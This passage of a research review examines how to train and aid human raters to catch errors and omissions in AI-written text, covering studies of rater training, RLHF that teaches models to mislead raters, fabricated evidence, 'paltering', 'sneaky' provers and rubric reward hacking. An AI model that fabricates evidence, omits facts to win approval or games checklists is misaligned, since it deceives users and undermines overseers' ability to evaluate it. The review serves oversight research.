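*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a workshop that included practice. For two hours, French pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models fail, discussed common problems in the models' answers, and worked in groups on predicting, judging and improving such answers. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike the ones in the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information, so the chatbot's answers to them tended to be generic or incomplete.

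After using one of the vague questions, pupils who had attended the workshop followed up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who had not. The workshop group also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Of these studies, this one comes closest to training people to notice that an AI's answer is incomplete, and the pupils applied the lesson to new material. But a pupil who follows up after every answer would also score well on the first measure.

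Pupils from the workshop accepted fewer of the vague questions (51.5% versus 66.7%) and slightly fewer of the good ones (74.4% versus 79.2%). The drop was larger for the vague questions, but not by enough to rule out chance, so the workshop may have made pupils more reluctant to accept suggestions in general.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If the absent pupils were weaker or less interested, the results overstate how much the workshop helped. Two days is also too short to show whether the gains lasted.

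### Worked examples and feedback

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) compared three short training methods for online workers judging whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3, an early large language model. Without training, the workers were right half the time, the same as guessing. They often relied on grammar and style, which GPT-3 could already imitate well.

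One group then read instructions to look for repetition and factual mistakes and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Another judged three practice texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. A third did the same with three pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by GPT-3. Each training group had 390 workers, and each worker judged five texts.

| Training | Correct | Texts judged machine-written | Pay per worker |
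|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 35% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | 52% | 37% | $1.25 |
| Single examples with feedback | 55% | 44% | $1.75 |
| Paired examples with feedback | 53% | 48% | $2.25 |

(The shares judged machine-written are averages over the three kinds of text.)

Only the single examples clearly improved accuracy, by five points, and the gain was too small to be reliable for stories, articles or recipes separately. Paired examples cost the most and made workers the most suspicious, but raised accuracy less than single examples did. Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the five-point gain, because a guesser who becomes more suspicious will catch more machine-written texts but also wrongly accuse more human ones, and will still be right half the time.

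The examples also changed what people looked at. In samples of 150 explanations, the share of comments about a text's content rose from 25% to 50%. That would help raters of summaries, who need to read for content, but these workers were trying to identify the author, not find flaws. Clark and colleagues also tested them immediately after training. The training used only three examples, so the result is weak evidence about a course with a hundred.

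### A trial with planted errors

A much older trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training helps reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, find errors. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Both courses covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a clinical trial. Every reviewer received the same three papers, several months apart, with nine major errors planted in each.

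On the paper they reviewed after training, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, and the untrained group found 2.13. Six months after training, the benefit was no longer apparent.

Without the untrained group, the *BMJ* would have underestimated the benefit of training. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, with no notable difference between the groups. The second paper's errors seem to have been harder to find, since untrained reviewers found fewer of them. Comparing only the trained reviewers' results on the two papers would have shown a gain of about half an error per paper instead of nearly a whole one.

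Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. The two trained groups did so 92% and 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the untrained group. Reviewers got credit only for identifying particular errors, so recommending rejection more often could not by itself explain the gain in detection. But a reviewer who lists more complaints will name more planted errors even if many of the other complaints are wrong. Every test paper had planted errors, so the trial could not show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good papers.

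Even the trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors. They spent no more time on their reviews than the other reviewers did. Schroter and colleagues also found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, which a reader may not detect from the methods and figures alone.

### Training people to notice what is missing

*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest test of training people to detect omissions. The texts were human-written reports of clinical trials. Chauvin and colleagues chose eight important areas from the CONSORT guidelines, which list what such a report should contain. The areas included side effects and the numbers of patients who dropped out. Their online form had a yes-or-no question for each required detail in an area. If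 a reviewer marked any detail as missing, the form counted the whole area as incomplete.

Chauvin and colleagues recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a trial report. In an online course, the novices practised on two extracts for each area and received feedback on every answer. Each novice then had up to 30 minutes to check one full report with the form. Chauvin and colleagues compared the results with the comments that the journals' ordinary reviewers had made on the same reports. Two experienced researchers had judged which areas were actually incomplete.

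The novices also checked whether each trial's main outcome matched the one its researchers had registered. Suppose the migraine researchers had registered the number of attacks as their main outcome, found no improvement, and reported hours of pain instead. Every figure in their report could be true, but the evidence would be selective.

| | Trained novices with the form | Ordinary reviewers |
|---|---|---|
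| Incomplete areas flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete areas wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| d′ for incomplete areas | 1.3 | −0.1 |
| Switched outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |
| d′ for switched outcomes | 1.0 | 0.8 |

(The d′ values are calculated from the rates above them.)

For missing information, the difference reflects much more than the novices' greater readiness to flag problems. The novices could tell complete areas from incomplete ones, while ordinary reviewers' comments did so no better than chance. For switched outcomes, d′ is similar in both columns, so the novices caught more mainly because they flagged problems more often. That comparison is rough, because only 36 reports had a switched outcome and the ordinary reviewers caught four of them.

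The false alarms were concentrated in certain areas. For side effects, novices flagged 69 of the 71 incomplete reports but also 44 of the 48 complete ones, so their flags barely distinguished incomplete reports from complete ones. For trial registration, a simple matter of fact, they flagged 16 of 18 incomplete reports and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest.

The form probably caused some of the false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly marks a detail as missing one time in ten, an area with two details gets a false alarm 19% of the time, and an area with six gets one 47% of the time. The experienced researchers counted an area as incomplete only if the gap would hinder someone combining the results of several trials, so in some of the false alarms the novices may have flagged real but less important gaps.

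During the course, novices were right on every practice extract about registration but on only 41% of those about side effects and 32% of those about dropouts. Side effects and dropouts were later among the areas where they raised the most false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a pass mark could improve the results. A separate pass mark for each area would be even better, because a rater could start checking registrations while still practising on side effects.

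The study can't separate the effects of the training from those of the form. It wasn't randomised, and the ordinary reviewers had many other things to assess and no instruction to look for missing details. It also had no later test, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasted.

The form may matter more than being told to check. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials, including two in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them of such checklists. The reminders had little or no effect on how complete the final reports were. That doesn't directly measure detection, since authors can ignore a reviewer's comment. But Fox and colleagues found a similar contrast with AI judges, which improved much more when they had to mark every item than when they only had the list.

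### When raters seem to improve

The average accuracy of a group of raters can rise without anyone improving if the less accurate raters leave. Suppose half of a company's raters are right 70% of the time and the other half 90%. The average is 80%, but it rises to 90% if the weaker half leave. Companies often cause this themselves by removing weaker raters. Pang and colleagues, for example, removed workers whose accuracy fell below 75% in any round. Changes in who took part may also explain some of the rise from 75.1% to 82.7% among the unaided raters studied by Jain and colleagues, since some people returned for later rounds and others did not.

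Comparing each rater with her own earlier scores solves this problem but not the others. Later outputs may be easier, and raters may learn the test's patterns instead of the skill. If every practice summary leaves out side effects, raters will learn to look for side effects but may still not notice when a summary omits the result for patients over 65. The later test should therefore use a different source and omit different kinds of facts, and an untrained group should rate the same outputs.

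### Experts and crowd workers

Knowledge of the subject can help people find flaws without an aid. In a study by Shen and colleagues, senior radiologists found far more planted errors than residents did. Expertise may also make people less likely to follow a wrong AI, though it offers only partial protection.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When shown a wrong AI label, the tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the online workers 75.5%. On the same questions without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly. The tutors therefore seem to have been better at resisting the wrong label, but not at judging the questions on their own.

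*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a similar pattern among 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 45.5%, respectively. These figures may not apply to text, because the task involved images and the first ten suggestions were all correct to build trust.

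Swaroop and colleagues split people into two groups by how often they followed the AI's bad recommendations. In the second experiment, people's behaviour in the first half predicted their behaviour in the second. A company could plant a few wrong critiques to find raters who accept critiques too readily, then give those raters more practice or have them work without critiques.

Experts are not always the better choice for finding omissions. In the study by Chauvin and colleagues, each report had an average of 2.5 ordinary reviewers, and even their combined comments covered only a fifth of the incomplete areas. A novice with a form and some training flagged far more. The experts might have outperformed the novice if they had used the same form, but nobody tested that. It would be sensible for trained novices to check whether each fact is present, and for experts to decide which facts belong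 on the list and which flagged gaps matter.

### A short training sequence

No study has tested a complete course for detecting omissions in AI-written text. The steps below combine parts that researchers have tried, mostly on other tasks, with untested ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain the interface and remove any countdown timer. | Nobody has tested interface instruction separately. Timers increased over-reliance on logic puzzles. |
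| 2. Show a worked example of an explicit error, an omission and selective evidence, plus a clean copy. | Single examples with feedback raised accuracy by five points at spotting machine-written text. Untested for these flaws. |
| 3. Have raters practise on flawed and clean outputs, with feedback after each one. | Tested for missing information in trial reports, but only together with a form. |
| 4. Give a final test on a new subject, without feedback, and set a pass mark for both detection and false alarms. | Chauvin and colleagues suggest a pass mark. Untested. |
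| 5. Have raters complete a checklist in their ordinary work. | Large gains in detection together with training, but also many false alarms. Email reminders alone did little. |
| 6. Repeat the test every few months and retrain raters whose scores have dropped. | The gains in the *BMJ* trial were gone after six months. Nobody has tested whether refreshers preserve them. |

The feedback in step 3 should cover false alarms as well as misses. If a rater passes "Patients had 30% fewer attacks on the drug", the feedback should show her the line about the 48 patients who stopped taking it. If she rejects a summary for leaving out the colour of the tablets, it should explain why a patient doesn't need to know that. Without feedback on false alarms, raters could learn that it is always safest to say something is missing.

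A company can test the whole sequence at little extra cost by delaying it for a random half of its new raters. Both halves would rate the same outputs before the second half starts the course, and again six months after the first half finishes. If the second half still has not taken the course by then, comparing the two halves will also show whether the gains have lasted.

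## Testing the aids on outputs optimized to persuade

Raters who pass a final test have shown that they can find planted flaws. The flaws that remain after RLHF may be harder to find, because training rewards whatever raters accept. If raters reject summaries claiming that attacks halved but approve summaries that leave out the side effects, training will make the false claim rare but won't remove the omission. An aid that helps raters find planted flaws may therefore do little to help them find those that remain after training.

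### The same questions before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared what raters missed in the outputs of small models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 raters judged answers to questions from QuALITY, a test whose stories were also used in several debate experiments. Raters saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct judgments, did not know which version of the model had written an output, and never saw the same question twice.

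The models were Llama 2 (2023) for reading and DeepSeek-Coder (2024) for programming. Both had about seven billion parameters, which made them weak even for 2024. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they imitated this habit by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

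| | Reading, reward from judged arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False approval rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong judgments, all outputs, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgments, all outputs, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after RLHF, but the models were correct hardly more often. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain why they rose. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs. The evidence is weakest for programming, where the increase among the ten students was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

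The raters had not become careless. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Both versions invented evidence or picked it selectively, but the trained model did so more convincingly. Asked whether the Belphins, characters in a story, are robots or aliens, the trained model wrongly chose aliens and quoted lines that seemed to fit. A rater wrote that the argument "provides the evidence needed". On another question it made up economic statistics, which also convinced a rater. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often, which removes a clue that had helped people reject wrong explanations in the study by Si and colleagues.

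RLHF changed wrong programs in a similar way, so that they could pass every one of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the one written before RLHF passed 58.3%. The earlier program was laid out clearly, so its mistake was easy to find. Programs written after RLHF were more tangled, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code.

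As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based directly on whether their outputs were correct. Correctness improved, and false approval rose much less. The training method was otherwise the same, which suggests that the reward caused the difference. They did not count omissions or selective evidence separately.

### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found two serious problems in the reading task. The program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered, according to GPT-4o. The reward models did not receive the stories. Because the language model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, training could teach the language model little except how to make its answers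 sound right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but supplied the full stories, used the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have full information either.

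The critique weakens the study as evidence about well-built RLHF, but it does not settle the matter. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups, without the human part. For programming, they found milder problems, such as a length limit that may have encouraged dense code. They didn't measure how convincing the 28% of answers that were still wrong were to raters. Suppose raters approved 70% of those. About 20% of all answers would then be both wrong and approved, compared with about 24% before training (51% wrong, of which raters approve 47%). The model would have improved overall while its remaining mistakes became harder to catch.

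The dispute matters less for testing an aid. Raters did approve more of these wrong outputs, whatever produced them, so the outputs are useful test material.

### People who hide flaws, models told to mislead, and models trained for approval

An output can mislead because a person hid a flaw in it on purpose, as the writers of misleading summaries did for Saunders and colleagues, because a developer told the model to mislead, or because the model's training rewarded approval. A method that works against one of these may not work against another. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that reads a model's internal activity almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model.

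Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied models told to mislead. People answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. For some people the model always argued for the correct answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right model 67%. Raters seldom get such feedback in ordinary work, so experience alone may not teach them which outputs to distrust.

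*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate experimental evidence on models trained for approval. A shopping assistant advised buyers who could see only the prices. When the assistant had no information about a feature the buyer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% of the time after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its internal estimates of the truth changed much less than its claims.

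Those false claims are explicit errors, but Liang and colleagues also report that RLHF increased "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead. Their example is a case of selective evidence, in which an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. An AI judge labelled the texts, and people who labelled some of them barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03–0.18, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). A test with selective evidence should therefore include a written statement of the false conclusion a reader would draw, such as "The drug works for patients of all ages", rather than rely on a vote about whether an output is misleading.

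### Comparing an aid on ordinary and optimized outputs

To find out whether an aid still works on persuasive outputs, a company has to test it on two sets of wrong outputs, with and without the aid:

1. Have a model answer the same questions before and after training for approval.
2. Keep the questions that both versions got wrong, and add sound outputs from both.
3. Assign raters at random to work with or without the aid. Show each rater only one output per question, without saying which version wrote it.
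4. Compare how far the aid lowers the false approval rate in each set.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| False approval rate | Without the aid | With the aid | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong outputs | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Optimized wrong outputs | 70% | 62% | 8 points |

About half of the gain disappears. A company that tested the aid only on ordinary outputs would expect its raters to approve 30% of wrong outputs, but they would approve 62% of the trained model's wrong outputs.

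The aid may also lead raters to flag more sound outputs. If the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15%, d′ increases from 1.41 to 1.56 on ordinary outputs but falls slightly, from 0.76 to 0.73, on optimized ones. The eight-point reduction on optimized outputs would then reflect only greater suspicion among raters.

Such a test has to be large. The aid's effects on the two sets differ by seven points. For that difference to reach two standard errors, the company would need about 740 judgments in each of the four cells, even if every judgment were independent. At three minutes each, those judgments would take nearly 150 hours, not counting time spent rating sound outputs. Wen and colleagues spent about 150 hours on their whole human study, which did not test an aid for raters.

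A company without two versions of a model can select outputs instead. It could have a model write 16 summaries of the migraine trial and check that all of them leave out the side effects. A summary picked at random would serve as the ordinary output, and the one the reward model scores highest would serve as the optimized output. Khan and colleagues selected their debaters' arguments in a similar way. Selection is a milder form of optimization than training, so an aid that passes this test could still fail on a trained model's outputs.

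### How close each aid has come to this test

In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that most work on helping raters had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors, and named the study by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. The main human experiments on each aid differ in where the misleading outputs came from:

| Aid | Source of the flaws | What the comparison lacked |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written critiques | People wrote misleading summaries or inserted bugs | Outputs from before and after training for approval |
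| Highlights and evidence | People wrote tricky claims, or models produced and defended wrong answers | The same |
| Item-by-item checks | Ordinary gaps in AI summaries and trial reports | Any output optimized to persuade |
| Opposing arguments | People and models defended an assigned wrong answer | Outputs from before and after training for approval |
| More time | Models trained for approval | A second time limit for the same task |
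| Training raters | Models trained for approval | A group of untrained raters |

Critiques have the best record so far, since they helped raters find flaws that people had hidden with some care. McAleese and colleagues also tested them on bugs produced by ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, but used only bugs that raters had already caught, which excluded the ones most likely to fool people. Debate helped against advisers chosen for their persuasiveness, though each adviser had been told which answer to defend. People over-rely on AI explanations, which is a reason to expect problems when the explanations themselves are optimized to persuade.

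The last two rows of the table come from the study by Wen and colleagues. More time might have helped the raters, since readers without a time limit do very well on QuALITY, but those readers had not first read a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. The raters were misled even though they had practised on ten outputs and the researchers had dismissed those who agreed blindly with the model. Untrained raters might have done worse.

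### Training the model to be easy to check

A developer can also change the outputs instead of helping the raters. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model with a reward for correctness alone, which did not encourage clear explanations. Its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable, while the answers remained mostly correct. Raters who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

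Their alternative repeats three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

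Over several rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and raters judged them faster and more reliably. This result comes from nearly 16,000 judgments by 75 raters. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct, but still less often correct than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form. It reports clearer solutions that are no less accurate, but leaves tests with people to future work.

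The sneaky solutions became harder for raters to judge over the rounds. That finding is shaky because the ten raters in the pilot saw the rounds in order over a month and could have become tired or more practised. If it holds, the same method could produce subtle flaws to test the aids on.

The method needs problems with known answers, and it does not address omissions. A maths problem contains everything needed to check its solution. A summary that says only "Patients had 30% fewer attacks on the drug" is already very easy to check, but it omits the side effects. To discourage that omission, the verifier would have to compare the summary with the trial report.

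### Training on the judgments of aided raters

When raters use an aid in their daily work, their judgments become training data, and the model learns to produce outputs that aided raters approve. The invented test of 200 summaries described earlier shows how this can go wrong. With the aid, raters approved far fewer summaries with an error, but the gap between their approval rates for clean copies and for summaries with an omission shrank from 20 points to 16. Training on the aided ratings would therefore reward the model less for mentioning the side effects than training on unaided ratings would.

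The problem gets worse if the aid has the same blind spots as the model. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions ended up hard to read. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although poorly chosen settings could also explain the result. Verifiers with a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked better, but a much smaller one made training unstable.

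The risk of shared blind spots is a reason to use a critic from a different model family and give it its own search of the source. The critic doesn't need to be small, and a weak one will miss more. A company can check for shared blind spots by collecting the omissions its model makes most often and testing whether the critic catches them as reliably as omissions planted at random.

### Meeting a checklist in form only

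An output can satisfy a vague checklist item such as "mentions side effects" without including the information the reader needs. When developers train a model on a fixed checklist, the model can learn to exploit such items.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how this develops when an AI judge ticks the checklist. The researchers trained a model on medical and science questions, each with its own checklist, and had three stronger AI judges review the ticks. With a weak judge in training, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned medical ticks at first and 65% later. With a better judge in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They ticked an item when the answer met only part of it, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a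 remark on the right topic in place of the specific fact.

Even with the better judge, training on medical questions made the model's answers longer and increased the number of incorrect claims in them. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent.

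A checklist meant to prevent omissions can therefore lead to more explicit errors if developers train on it without separately checking for those errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the strong judges' ticks with those of human experts, but the AI judges gave the verdicts on whole answers. AI judges without a list often overlook omissions, so they may have undervalued what the longer answers added. That weakness less easily explains the fall in correctness.

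### Rotating the checks and auditing the results

One response is to change the checklist during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each list at every training step, so that no single item earned a reward every time. A stronger AI judge that played no part in training scored the quality of the outputs. On science questions, its scores fell 21.5 points from their peak when the list stayed fixed, 18.0 points when about 30% of the items were dropped, and 16.4 points when about half were, so dropping items reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

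Rotation works poorly when several items cover the same requirement. If each item is dropped independently with probability f, a requirement covered by r items disappears only with probability f^r. For example, if half the items are dropped and three cover the same requirement, it disappears 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar items together, which removes the requirement half the time and further improved the results. For human raters, a company could draw the less important items from a large pool. It should not rotate out a critical item such as side effects, but it can vary the wording and ask for the specific figure.

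Other papers change the items or how they earn credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups items into sets that an answer must satisfy jointly, so it is harder to make up for a missing fact with easy ticks elsewhere. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the list in response to the model's answers. It also deletes the passage that earned a tick and checks whether the judge still gives the tick. If so, the tick did not depend on the passage. This test would be easy to copy. Like rotation, these methods were developed for AI judges, so their value for human raters is uncertain.

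A company can also keep a second critic and a second checklist out of training and use them only for evaluation. They serve the same purpose as the stronger judges in these experiments, since the model has had no chance to adapt to them.

The most trustworthy check, and the most expensive, is to have experts read the source without a time limit. They need to review only a random sample, but it must include outputs that aided raters approved. If experts audit 200 approved summaries and find a critical omission in 20, the company can estimate the rate at 10%, give or take about four points. The experts should judge each summary before seeing the aid's comments, or they may overlook what the aid overlooks.

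Repeating the audit during training matters more than any single result. Raters who are always too lenient will give higher scores than the experts, but a constant bias cannot make the raters' scores rise while the experts' scores fall. If that happens, the company should stop training on the current ratings and look at what the experts found. The audit can also provide the feedback that people needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. As raters learn from it, the model will indirectly learn from it too, so each audit needs new outputs and some experts whose findings the raters never see.
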